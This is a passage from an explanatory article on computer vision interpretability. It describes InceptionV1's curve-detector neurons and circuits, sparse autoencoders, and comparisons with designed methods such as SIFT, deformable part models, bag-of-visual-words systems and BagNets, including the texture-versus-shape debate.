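The researchers found combing in many networks, including some trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet's objects. It also occurs in neurons that detect straight lines. They offer several explanations:

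- Many curved objects have perpendicular marks, such as the spokes of a wheel or the minute marks on a clock.
- Responding to short lines may help the neurons detect fur.
- Perpendicular lines may make a curve stand out more from its surroundings than a plain background does.
- Combing may be a side effect of a convenient way to connect neurons.

It isn't clear which of these explanations is right. Marks on round objects can't fully explain why straight-line detectors also show combing, though straight objects such as rulers and fences have perpendicular marks too. The last explanation depends on the neurons' connections, which *Curve Circuits* (2021) analyses. Whatever its cause, combing complicates the claim that these neurons are pure curve detectors, because they respond to something besides curves. Cammarata and colleagues don't count combing as a separate function.

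### Tracing curves with the neurons

Unlike a Hough transform, a curve neuron doesn't output the radius of the curve. A moderate activation could come from a curve that is too flat, slightly rotated, or unusually textured. Comparing the ten neurons helps determine the curve's orientation, but is much less useful for determining its radius because they all respond to curves of many radii.

Cammarata and colleagues built a prototype that uses the network to produce equations for the curves in a photograph. Their attribution pictures highlight the photograph's lines and curves, although combing adds unwanted perpendicular lines. The prototype replaces the pixels of such a picture with splines, which are smooth curves defined by equations. It then adjusts the splines by backpropagation, much as feature visualization adjusts pixels.

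The researchers also used the prototype to trace butterflies. They first analysed the network's activations on many photographs to find groups of neurons that respond to butterflies in general. The program could then use those groups and the splines to fit curves to butterflies automatically. Steger's program can follow a thin line very precisely, but it cannot select the lines that belong to a butterfly.

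Cammarata and colleagues did not compare their prototype in detail with the best curve-detection algorithms, and they think classical algorithms tuned for tracing would probably do better. But they also describe detecting curves across a wide variety of photographs as an arguably unsolved problem in classical computer vision. Both can be true because a program tuned to trace roads in aerial photographs doesn't have to work on pictures of clocks, dogs and coffee cups. A fair comparison would test the methods on both kinds of image and measure how many curves each method misses and how accurately it traces the ones it finds.

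## How the network builds its curve detectors

Drawings and photographs show what the curve neurons of mixed3b respond to, and the weights show how the network produces those responses.

### From edges to curves

The network builds its curve detectors across all five of the catalogued layers. The Gabor filters in conv2d0 feed the complex Gabor neurons in conv2d1, which feed detectors for rough lines, cleaner lines and small curves in conv2d2. Mixed3a combines these into further line detectors and early curve detectors, and mixed3b combines those into the ten curve neurons. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues call such a group of neurons and the weights between them a circuit. They say that the curve neurons get their main inputs from earlier curve and line detectors, and that many other neurons connect to them with small weights.

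At each step, a neuron has positive weights for earlier neurons that match the direction of its shape at each point. For example, a neuron that detects an arch, the top of a circle, takes input from detectors for short lines that rise, stay level or fall. Each detector outputs 10 when it finds its line. If the neuron has a weight of 1 for a rising line on the left, a level line in the middle and a falling line on the right, an arch gives it a total of 30.

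A straight level line gives 10, because it matches only in the middle. (The real curve neurons also respond partially to straight edges.) A bowl, the bottom of a circle, also gives 10, because it falls on the left, is level in the middle and rises on the right. With added weights of −1 for a falling line on the left and a rising line on the right, the arch still gives 30, but the bowl's total drops to −10, which ReLU turns into 0.

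Colour enters the circuit through the line detectors. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a horizontal line detector with positive weights for colour contrasts across the line, whatever the two hues, and negative weights for contrasts along it. This may be one reason the curve neurons respond more strongly when the two sides of a curve have different colours.

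### Excitation and inhibition between curves

The clearest part of the circuit connects the early curve detectors of mixed3a to the curve neurons of mixed3b. Each connection is a 5 by 5 grid of weights. When the two neurons detect curves in the same orientation, the positive weights trace the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The later neuron therefore responds to small curves at every point along the larger one, each aligned with its tangent there.

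An early detector that faces a slightly different way has stronger weights on the side of the curve it matches better. For an arch, an early detector tilted to the left has its strongest weights on the left.

Each mixed3b curve detector has negative weights, all along its curve, from early curve detectors that face the opposite way. This probably explains why the mixed3b neurons lack the echoes found in earlier layers, where many curve neurons respond weakly to a curve turned by 180 degrees. Suppose an early arch detector outputs 10 for an arch and 3 for a bowl, and an early bowl detector does the reverse. A later neuron that subtracts the bowl detector's output from the arch detector's gets 7 for an arch and −7 for a bowl, and ReLU removes the echo by changing the −7 to 0.

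The conference abstract *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds* argues that the common practice of describing a circuit only by the parts a neuron adds together, such as the lines in a curve, leaves out the negative weights, which make up about half the weights in a typical network. In the arch example, the positive weights alone can't distinguish a bowl from a straight line.

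The published weight diagrams are a good guide to the circuit, but they also simplify the connections. Between the two layers, InceptionV1 first uses a 1 by 1 convolution to reduce the number of channels, then applies the 5 by 5 filters. Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights, which ignores a ReLU between them. If both weights on a path are −1, their product is 1, so the diagram shows excitation. In the network, an input of 10 becomes −10 after the first weight, and ReLU sets it to 0 unless other inputs outweigh it.

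### The same weights, rotated

The circuits for the different curve neurons are approximately rotated copies. If the curve turns by 90 degrees, the strip of positive weights turns with it, and the inputs come from early detectors at the new orientation. Olah and colleagues call this equivariance, meaning that rotating the image has the same effect as switching from one curve neuron to another. They illustrate it with four neurons 90 degrees apart, chosen for their clean weights and even spacing, but the full set of ten is less regular.

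A designer can rotate a Gabor filter by changing one number, the angle θ in its formula. InceptionV1 had to learn each orientation separately. Convolution makes a neuron apply the same weights at every position, but nothing in the architecture links the weights of a neuron that detects arches to those of one that detects bowls.

Researchers can build a network so that some of its features must be transformed copies of one another. A 2011 model used sparse coding with a single Gabor filter, which it shifted, rotated and resized to produce all the others. Olah and colleagues trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1 in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to be invariant to rotation. They made no effort to tune it, and its accuracy was very poor. Its mixed3b layer still contained curve detectors, along with counterparts of InceptionV1's boundary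 and fur detectors, so enforcing the symmetry didn't produce an entirely different set of features.

Ordinary networks trained separately, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a version of ResNet, also contain curve detectors. Olah and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal. To show that these networks also share the circuit, researchers would have to identify the earlier neurons in each one and find the same pattern of weights between them.

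### Setting the weights by hand

People can find a plausible story in almost any pattern of weights, so the researchers tested their account by building a network from it. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. Olah calls it a clean-room reimplementation, meaning that the researchers wrote the weights from their description of the circuit instead of copying them from InceptionV1.

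The job involves around 50,000 weights. A short program can set them because so many are rotated copies of the same few patterns.

*Curve Circuits* (2021) compares the hand-set neurons with InceptionV1's learned neurons by measuring how both respond to drawn curves of many orientations and radii. Across that range, the hand-set neurons respond approximately as the learned ones do.

Mahendran and Vedaldi translated two hand-designed algorithms, SIFT and HOG, into network weights. Here, researchers worked in the opposite direction. They worked out an algorithm from the weights of a trained network, then used it to write a curve detector by hand.

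The experiment shows that lines and small curves, combined along the tangent with inhibition from the opposite side, are enough to produce most of the neurons' responses to drawn curves. It could have failed if, for instance, the long tail of small weights had been essential to those responses.

This result doesn't show that InceptionV1 computes its responses in exactly this way, because different weights can give similar outputs. Drawn curves are also the easiest case. The hand-set network doesn't share the learned neurons' tolerance of different colours and textures, so some of the learned weights it omits may provide that tolerance. A match on drawings is also weak evidence of a match on photographs, as in the case of neuron 113 in AlexNet, which appeared to detect corners. To test whether the hand-set neurons can play the same role, researchers would have to substitute them for the learned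 ones in InceptionV1 and measure how accurately the network still classifies photographs.

### Neurons with several meanings

This account treats each neuron as detecting one kind of thing, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of stimuli. One neuron in mixed4e, a later layer, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each represents 25 possible relationships.

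Neuron 44 in conv2d1, the early layer that contains the complex Gabor neurons, didn't fit any of the catalogue's families. Gorton found that it contributes to several features, including brightness gradients in various directions, colour contrasts and complex Gabor filters.

A likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using combinations of neurons. Four neurons can form six different pairs, so they could represent six features if each feature activated its own pair. Each neuron would then respond to three unrelated features. This works as long as the features rarely occur together. If the features for pairs (1, 2) and (3, 4) occur together, all four neurons activate, just as they would for the features for pairs (1, 3) and (2, 4).

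A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the original features from such combinations. It describes the list of a layer's activations at one position, x, as

x ≈ b + Σ f_i d_i

where b is a constant, each d_i is a direction (a fixed combination of neurons), and f_i is the amount of that direction present. Training adjusts the directions to reduce the squared error of this description plus a penalty, λ Σ f_i, on the total amount used. In the four-neuron example, it should learn six directions, one for each pair.

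A sparse autoencoder calculates the amount of every feature in an input at once, using a single layer and a ReLU, whereas Olshausen and Field's sparse coding needs a separate search for each input.

Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1's activations for ImageNet photographs. For mixed3b, the autoencoder had eight times as many directions as neurons and covered only the branch with 5 by 5 filters, where the curve neurons are concentrated. Gorton then tested the directions with drawn curves like those Cammarata and colleagues had used. Some directions closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations in the gaps between them. The network therefore represents curves at some of the orientations that seemed to be missing, although it has no single neuron devoted to any of them.

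For example, the autoencoder split neuron 359, a double curve detector, mainly into three directions: one for each of its two curves and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third direction was an autoencoder error and trained two more autoencoders with larger values of λ. As λ rose, the third direction's strongest response fell, while the strongest responses of the two single-curve directions rose.

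This supports the idea that neuron 359 combines two separate features, but the number of features depends partly on λ, which the researcher chooses. The directions are also incomplete. When Gorton later trained an autoencoder on all the branches of mixed3b together, no direction lay entirely within the 5 by 5 branch. The directions most concentrated in that branch had only about 80% of their positive weight there, and they tended to be curve detectors.

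### One block for every orientation

A curve can have any orientation, so even a long list of separate curve features may be the wrong description. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that the curve neurons and Gorton's directions are both slices of one continuous feature.

They attribute the slicing to the autoencoder's sparsity penalty. Suppose that a layer represents orientation as a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ). Describing the point exactly takes two numbers. An autoencoder can instead place 12 directions around the circle, 30 degrees apart, and use only the nearest. That direction is never more than 15 degrees off, so the squared error is at most 7% of the point's squared length. When the penalty is strong, using one direction instead of two lowers the total loss despite this error, so the autoencoder learns 12 curve features where the layer has one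 circle.

Fel and colleagues group the directions into blocks and limit how many blocks can be active, rather than how many directions. An active block can use all its directions without counting further toward the limit. The length of its contribution measures how strongly the feature is present, and its position within the block shows which version is present. An image gradient works the same way, since its length gives the strength of an edge and its angle gives the direction.

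The first test of the method used artificial data made by adding together points from known shapes, such as circles and spheres. Single blocks recovered between 93% and 97% of the variation in each shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder and a ceiling of 99%. Because the data were sums of the kind of shape the method assumes, this confirms that the method works when its assumption is true.

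In InceptionV1, one block with 16 directions responded to drawn curves of every orientation. Fel and colleagues turned a curve through a full circle and split the block's changing output into Fourier modes, which are waves that repeat a whole number of times per turn:

m(θ) = Σ_k (p_k cos kθ + q_k sin kθ)

Here m(θ) is the block's output for a curve at angle θ minus the block's average output, and p_k and q_k are fixed lists of numbers.

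| Mode | Repeats after | Share of the block's variance | Share before the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360° | 58.9% | 43.6% |
| 2 | 180° | 18.3% | 25.9% |
| 3 | 120° | 12.0% | 16.8% |
| 4 | 90° | 7.2% | 7.4% |

The first three modes account for 89% of the variance. There is no sharp cut-off after them, since the fourth is more than half as large as the third.

Fourier modes can describe any response that repeats every 360 degrees, including noise, so finding several of them proves little without a baseline. When Fel and colleagues gave the same block an artificial input that contained only the first mode, its output also contained only that mode. They then added random noise with as much variance as the higher modes in the real input, and the second and third modes each accounted for only about 0.04% of the output's variance. The real shares are hundreds of times larger. Neither random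 noise nor the block itself can explain the higher modes, so they must come from InceptionV1.

The measured modes could also come from separate neurons. If ten neurons each responded to a different orientation, with bell-shaped tuning curves of equal height and a standard deviation of 25 degrees, their combined activity would have 54% of its variance in the first mode, 30% in the second and 12% in the third, whatever their spacing. These shares are fairly close to the measured ones, especially those before the block. Any narrow response contains higher modes, so it is impossible to tell from the modes whether the neurons are slices of one feature or the feature is a summary of ten neurons.

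Fel and colleagues also use the second mode to explain an earlier report that some families of curve neurons repeat after a 180-degree rotation. This link is doubtful because Olah and colleagues give edge and line detectors as their examples of families that repeat this way, and the ten curve neurons of mixed3b distinguish a curve from the same curve rotated 180 degrees.

Better evidence for blocks comes from compression. In DINOv3, a recent vision transformer, Fel and colleagues found that encoding activations with blocks took fewer bits than encoding them with single directions at the same level of error, and that the best block size was usually two to four directions. A similar comparison for InceptionV1's curve neurons would test the claim more directly than the Fourier modes do.

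### Comparison with steerable filters

Designers had also found a way to cover every orientation with a few measurements. In 1991, Freeman and Adelson described steerable filters, whose response at any angle is a fixed mix of a few basis responses. The simplest version uses the horizontal and vertical derivatives of a smoothed image:

R(θ) = cos θ R_x + sin θ R_y

SIFT's orientation bins use the same formula, which gives the exact response at any angle for every image without applying another filter.

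This filter responds to a wide range of angles. Its response to an edge follows the cosine of the difference in angle and falls to half at 60 degrees. Narrower tuning takes more basis filters. A second derivative, for example, needs three:

R(θ) = cos²θ R_xx + 2 cos θ sin θ R_xy + sin²θ R_yy

In general, the number of basis filters depends on how many Fourier modes the filter's pattern contains as one goes around its centre.

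The curve block has a similar structure. Each of its modes supplies two numbers, one following cos kθ and the other sin kθ, so six numbers cover the first three modes. If the modes are well separated and equally strong at every orientation, a neuron that adds these numbers with suitable fixed weights can have the response

r(θ) = c₁ cos(θ − θ₀) + c₂ cos 2(θ − θ₀) + c₃ cos 3(θ − θ₀)

where θ₀ is its preferred orientation. Using the first mode alone, the response falls to half at 60 degrees, as it does for the simplest steerable filter. With equal amounts of all three, it falls to half at about 29 degrees. Changing θ₀ changes only the weights of the mix, so the same six numbers could supply curve neurons for every orientation.

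Fel and colleagues claim that the block represents orientation through a few Fourier modes, and they compare it instead with the energy model that Adelson and Bergen proposed in 1985 for the visual cortex. That model adds the squared outputs of filters with the same orientation and different phases, much as the scattering transform combines its pairs of wavelets. Fel and colleagues point out that this sum discards the pattern's phase, while the block keeps the curve's orientation. Steerable filters also keep orientation, so they match the block more closely on this point.

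The likeness is only partial. Derivative filters can be steered on any image because steering follows from the formula for a derivative. The curve block's modes, however, were measured on drawn curves after several layers of ReLU, and small changes to the drawings can sharply alter a curve neuron's response. Exact steering would also require each mode to trace a circle as the curve rotates. Fel and colleagues show that the loops wind the right number of times, but a flattened loop could do the same, and it would make a neuron's peak response depend on its preferred orientation.

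The analysis also does not show that later layers use the block as a unit. One test would be to replace the block's output for one curve with its output for a curve at another orientation, and check whether the neurons in mixed4a respond as if the curve had turned. Fel and colleagues intervened in this way in SDXL, an image generator, where setting one block to different positions produced different pictures of pretzels.

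## From local features to whole objects

A SIFT descriptor or a curve neuron covers only a small patch of a photograph, so a recognition system must combine many local features into a decision about a whole object. Designers mainly used either visual words, which count local features regardless of position, or deformable part models, which look for particular parts in particular places. Researchers have found signs of both methods in trained classifiers.

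### Visual words and Fisher vectors

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) compares describing an image with visual words to describing a document by how often each word occurs, regardless of word order.

Images have no ready-made vocabulary, so designers have to build one. A clustering algorithm, often k-means, sorts a large collection of descriptors into groups, and the average of each group becomes a visual word. To describe a new photograph, the program matches each descriptor to the nearest word and counts the matches for each word.

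Suppose descriptors had only two numbers and the vocabulary were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A photograph with the descriptors (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0), (0.1, 0.9) and (1, 0.8) would have the histogram 2, 1, 1. A classifier such as an SVM then receives the histogram.

A small vocabulary gives different patterns the same word, and a large one can give similar patches different words. Designers did not agree on the best size. In the plant contest that Goëau and colleagues describe, one team used 1,200 words, another used 500 to 4,000 depending on the type of photograph, and a third used about 200,000.

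Counting also discards how far each descriptor was from its word. Fisher vectors keep some of this information. They use a mixture model, whose components each have a mean and a spread, and record how an image's descriptors differ from both. Suppose a component has a mean of 10. If two descriptors near it are 8 and 12, their average difference from the mean is 0 and their average squared difference is 4. If they are 14 and 14, the two averages are 4 and 16. A histogram would record 2 in both cases. (The full formula also divides by the component's spread and lets a descriptor count partly towards several components.)

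The extra detail makes the description much longer. The Hungarian team's plant entry used 256 components and descriptors of 80 numbers. With those settings, a standard Fisher vector would have 2 × 256 × 80 = 40,960 numbers, while a histogram of 256 visual words has 256. Neither representation records where in the photograph a descriptor came from.

### Deformable part models

A deformable part model represents position explicitly. It has a coarse template for the whole object, called the root filter, and typically eight finer templates for its parts. People chose this structure and the HOG features that the templates are applied to, but training sets the templates' weights.

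Each part has an expected position relative to the root, and moving away from it incurs a cost. At a location s, the model's score is

R(s) + Σ_p max_q [F_p(q) − d_p(s + v_p − q)]

where R is the root filter's score, F_p(q) is the score of part p at position q, v_p is the part's expected offset from the root and d_p is the displacement cost. In one dimension, the cost of a displacement r is ar² + br, and training sets a and b separately for each part.

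As an example, take the front wheel in a model of a bicycle, with a = 1 and b = 0.

| Displacement in cells | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel template's score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Displacement cost | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Score minus cost | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

The best position is two cells to the right, where the wheel adds 5. If the root scores 6, the bicycle scores 11 before any other parts are counted. With a = 3, the penalty for moving two cells would be 12, so the wheel would stay in its expected place and add only 3.

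An object looks different from the front and from the side, so a category usually has several of these models, called components. The highest-scoring component at each location determines the final score.

### Writing the part model as a network

Computer vision researchers usually treated part models and convolutional networks as separate approaches. Girshick, Iandola and colleagues (2014), in *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved that a network can carry out the part model's detection algorithm exactly. The conference version appeared in 2015. Their network has four steps:

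1. Convolve the features with the root filter and each part filter, which gives one map of scores per filter.
2. Pool each part's map, allowing for displacement costs.
3. Stack the maps and convolve them with an "object geometry" filter. This has a single weight of 1 in each channel, at the part's expected offset, and zeros everywhere else, so it adds the root's score to the part scores from the right places.
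4. Take the maximum over the components at each location.

Networks already had a unit for the last step, called maxout. The pooling step was new. Ordinary max pooling replaces the value at position p with

M(p) = max f(q), over positions q within k cells of p

while the part model computes what mathematicians call a distance transform:

D(p) = max [f(q) − d(p − q)], over all positions q

If d is zero within k cells and infinite beyond them, the second formula becomes the first, so max pooling is a special case of the distance transform. In the bicycle example, max pooling gives 3 over one cell on each side and 9 over two. The distance transform gives 5 because it includes the distant match but lowers its score.

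Mahendran and Vedaldi had already translated HOG into network layers, so the whole detector can be a convolutional network, from pixels to final score. The proof does not cover models whose parts constrain one another in a loop, because finding the best arrangement of those parts takes repeated approximation, which a network with a fixed number of layers can't reproduce exactly.

As with SIFT, training won't necessarily find an algorithm just because the network can express it. Some later designers built movable parts directly into networks. *DeepID-Net* (2014) describes a pooling layer that learns its displacement penalties by backpropagation. In *Deformable Convolutional Networks* (2017), extra convolutional layers predict where each filter should sample its input, an idea that the paper likens to deformable part models.

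### Replacing HOG with learned features

Writing the part model as a network made it natural to try other features in place of HOG. Girshick and colleagues trained part models on features from the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, keeping its ImageNet weights fixed.

They tested the detectors on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of photographs with 20 categories of object. A detector has to name each object and draw a box around it. The score, mean average precision, is high when a detector finds most of the objects with few false alarms, and it is averaged over the categories.

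| Detector | Score, VOC 2007 |
|---|---|
| HOG, root filters only | 25.2 |
| HOG, eight parts | 33.7 |
| AlexNet layer 5, root filters only | 43.3 |
| AlexNet layer 5, eight parts | 44.4 |
| AlexNet layer 5 with max pooling, root filters only | 45.2 |

Adding parts raised the score by 8.5 points with HOG but by only 1.1 points with learned features. Girshick and colleagues suggest that the fifth-layer neurons already act as part detectors. One neuron responded to faces and another to cat heads, for example, whereas a HOG cell describes only local gradients. The result in the last row, obtained without separate part templates, supports this idea. A 3 by 3 max-pooling step let the features shift slightly, and the root filter learned how to combine them.

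The 11.5-point gap between the best HOG model and the best learned one overstates the effect of the features, because Girshick and colleagues also changed the training. They used badly placed boxes around real objects as negative examples, which trained the detector to place its boxes more precisely. Without these examples, the learned-feature model scored 38.8, 5.1 points above HOG. AlexNet was also trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, which the HOG detector never used.

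Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, had already introduced R-CNN, a detector with no part templates. It proposes about 2,000 regions that might contain objects, stretches or squeezes each one to AlexNet's input size, and classifies the network's features with a linear SVM for each category. R-CNN was a test of whether AlexNet's success would carry over to detection, which researchers had argued about at the 2012 ImageNet workshop.

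On the 2010 version of PASCAL VOC, R-CNN scored 53.7, or 50.2 without its final step of correcting the boxes. A HOG part model scored 33.4. A visual-word system that scored 35.1 is a closer comparison because it used the same method as R-CNN to propose regions. It kept some information about position by dividing each region into grids of different sizes and counting visual words separately in each cell. It needed about 360,000 numbers per region, while R-CNN used 4,096.

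R-CNN's advantage came partly from further training on the detection task. Without that training, using AlexNet's ImageNet weights and the same layer of features as the part model, it scored 44.2 on the 2007 photographs, about the same as the part model's 45.2. So the choice between proposed regions and a sliding template made little difference overall. Later detectors, trained end to end from pixels to bounding boxes, scored far higher than either.

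### Classifying with small patches

Networks outperformed both designed methods, but they might still combine local features in a similar way. To find out how much a classifier can do without using how features are arranged, Brendel and Bethge built BagNets. They changed most of the 3 by 3 filters in a ResNet-50 to 1 by 1, so that each final feature depends on a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. A linear classifier scores each patch for every category, and the network averages these scores over the photograph, so moving the patches around doesn't change the average.

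The BagNet reached 87.6% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet with 33-pixel patches, each covering about 2% of a 224-pixel photograph. With 17-pixel patches it reached 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports 70.0% for the 9-pixel version. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 92.9%, and the best systems based on visual words and Fisher vectors had reached about 75%.

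BagNets add up local evidence like a visual-word system, but without assigning patches to words. Because the sum is linear, Brendel and Bethge could see exactly which patches contributed most. A patch of fingers against a greenish background was among the best evidence for a tench, a large fish, because the photographs often show an angler holding the fish. Flamingos' beaks were also strong evidence, although they led to confusion with storks.

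This shows how much of ImageNet a system can solve without using the arrangement of local features. Brendel and Bethge ran several separate tests of whether ordinary networks also ignore that arrangement.

One test used photographs scrambled by an algorithm that preserves the average statistics of a network's features but not their positions. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled images hard to recognise. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the algorithm preserves the kind of statistics that VGG networks compute. The algorithm is known to work poorly with ResNets, so the test provides little evidence about them.

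A better test compares the effects of covering several patches separately and together. If covering a bicycle's wheel lowers the bicycle score by 3 and covering its saddle lowers it by 2, covering both must lower the score of a linear bag of features by exactly 5. The score of a network that depends on how the parts fit together could fall by more or less. Brendel and Bethge covered patches making up about a quarter of each photograph and measured how well the separate drops predicted the combined drop. VGG-16 behaved much like a bag of features for patches more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks deviated more from the prediction.

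They also used BagNets to choose which patches to hide from ordinary networks. Hiding the 100 most important 8-by-8-pixel squares, about 13% of the photograph, lowered the average probability a network gave its top category to 0.15 for VGG-16, 0.26 for ResNet-50 and 0.37 for ResNet-152. For every network, hiding the BagNet's patches lowered this probability more than hiding those chosen by standard methods that had access to the network's own weights. The networks therefore depend on many of the same patches as BagNets, although the deeper ones can partly compensate for losing them.

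Brendel and Bethge conclude that networks improved on older bag-of-features systems mostly by tuning local features better, rather than by adopting a fundamentally different strategy. The evidence supports this fairly well for VGG-16, but less well for the deeper networks.

### The dog-head circuit

Some neurons in InceptionV1 do depend on how features are arranged. Olah and colleagues describe a circuit that recognises dog heads over four layers, with one pathway for heads facing left and another for heads facing right. Neurons in each pathway have negative weights for their counterparts in the other, which makes the two directions easier to tell apart. Later neurons have positive weights for both pathways, so they respond whichever way the dog is facing.

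The weights also specify positions. A neuron for a left-facing head with a neck responds only when the head is on the correct side of the neck. Where the left-facing and right-facing pathways join, the positive weights extend in a different direction for each kind of head, so that the snouts end up in the same place. A car-detecting neuron in mixed4c has positive weights for windows at the top of its input area and wheels at the bottom. A simpler neuron could have added up eyes, fur and snouts regardless of their positions, as a bag-of-visual-words model does with its features.

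This circuit closely resembles a deformable part model. The left and right pathways correspond to components for two views, and the position-dependent weights serve the same function as the object geometry filter. But the dog-head neurons add the two pathways, whereas a part model takes the maximum over its components. The pathways also inhibit each other, unlike the components of a part model.

The evidence comes mainly from weights and visualizations. Olah and colleagues planned to test their account by editing the weights, but the article reports no such test. They also mention that eyes, fur and other parts connect more directly to the later head detectors, bypassing the two pathways. The circuit shows that InceptionV1 can represent the arrangement of parts, but it doesn't show how much the final classification depends on it.

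The dog-head circuit and BagNets are compatible. InceptionV1 averages its last convolutional layer over the whole image before classifying, much as a BagNet averages its patches. InceptionV1's features are larger, though, because neurons in that layer cover enough of the photograph to include a whole head. A network could arrange eyes and snouts into heads and still classify mainly by adding up evidence from heads, fur and grass.

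### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether people and networks rely more on texture or shape to classify images when the two conflict. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the texture of another, to make 1,280 images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks then sorted the images into 16 categories.

Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. AlexNet did so 42.9% of the time, InceptionV1 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. These percentages exclude the many answers that matched neither.

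Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time. Its architecture was unchanged, so the preference for texture had come from the training data. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches reached only 10.0% top-5 accuracy on the repainted images, even after training on them, confirming that the repainting had removed most of the useful local evidence.

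Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, question how Geirhos and colleagues interpreted the conflict images. They point out that the "texture" often included colours and pieces of outline, and that it covered the background as well as the object, so the images contained more texture than shape. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons for each category, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

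In their own experiment, they removed one kind of evidence at a time. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. A 6 by 6 grid disrupted local shape as well. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but mostly preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to grey. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

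| Tested | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Disrupting local shape lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with basic training far more than reducing texture did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

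### Why the conclusions differ

The two experiments measure different things. Suppose texture adds 5 points to a category's score, shape adds 4, and a network needs 3 points to recognise an object. On an image of a cat with elephant skin, elephant scores 5 and cat scores 4, so the network answers elephant. But if a filter removes the fur texture from a normal photograph of a cat, the outline still gives 4 points, which is enough. This network would classify by texture whenever the two cues conflict, but could still recognise objects by shape alone.

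The researchers also distinguish texture from shape differently. Geirhos and colleagues count many bottles side by side as a texture, although each bottle has an outline. Burgert and colleagues would call much of that outline local shape. Both kinds of evidence are local, so relabeling texture as local shape doesn't conflict with Brendel and Bethge's account.

The shuffling results are close to what a bag of features would produce. Tiles in the 3 by 3 grid are about 75 pixels wide and leave about 45% of 33-pixel patches uncut. Tiles in the 6 by 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide and leave under 3% uncut. A classifier that adds up evidence from 33-pixel patches should therefore lose much less accuracy with the larger tiles, as ResNet-50 did. This is only a prediction, because Burgert and colleagues did not test BagNets. The false edges between tiles may also have lowered accuracy.

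The new experiment also has a weakness, because it reduced shape more than texture. Burgert and colleagues measured both effects on ImageNet photographs and found that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A stronger filter might have lowered accuracy more, but it would also have blurred the outlines. Another limitation is that a ResNet-50 had classified most of the test photographs with great confidence. On the full 1,000 ImageNet categories, accuracy averaged 62% of its original level after texture was reduced and 24% after local shape was disrupted, so texture mattered more there than the table suggests.

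Both experiments indicate that training strongly affects which evidence a network uses. After the 6 by 6 shuffle, ResNet-50 kept 28% of its accuracy with basic training and 62% with a modern training procedure. Burgert and colleagues caution that some modern procedures alter training images in ways that resemble the test, such as blanking out square blocks. Newer designs don't guarantee an improvement, since EfficientNet kept only 24% and MobileNetV3 22%.

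## Where designed features are still used

Networks have replaced designed features in most systems that label or locate objects, but SIFT is still widely used to find the same physical point in two photographs. With enough matched points, a program can work out where each camera was and build a three-dimensional model of the scene.

### How SIFT finds and matches points

SIFT's detector looks for light and dark spots. It blurs the image with Gaussian filters of increasing width and subtracts each blurred copy from the one before:

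D(x, y, σ) = G_σ ∗ I − G_kσ ∗ I

Here I is the image, G_σ is a Gaussian filter of width σ, and k is the ratio between successive widths. Lowe subtracts in the opposite order, which only changes the sign. A difference of Gaussians is close to the Laplacian of Gaussian, the spot filter that Bertoni and colleagues' network learned in its extra layer.

Suppose a spot has a brightness of 1 at its centre and fades outwards as a Gaussian of width s. Blurring lowers the centre to s²/(s² + σ²). With k = 2, the differences at the centre are:

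| Width of spot | σ = 1 and 2 | σ = 2 and 4 | σ = 4 and 8 | σ = 8 and 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 pixels | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 5.7 pixels | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

If the camera moves to half the distance, the spot doubles in size. The peak moves one column to the right and keeps its height, so the program can work out the spot's size from the peak's position. Real detectors use finer steps, often three for each doubling.

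A pixel becomes a candidate keypoint if its value of D is larger or smaller than the values of all 26 of its neighbours. Eight of these are at the same level of blur, and nine each are at the levels above and below. The detector then estimates each candidate's position to a fraction of a pixel. It drops faint candidates and those on straight edges, where one point looks much like the next.

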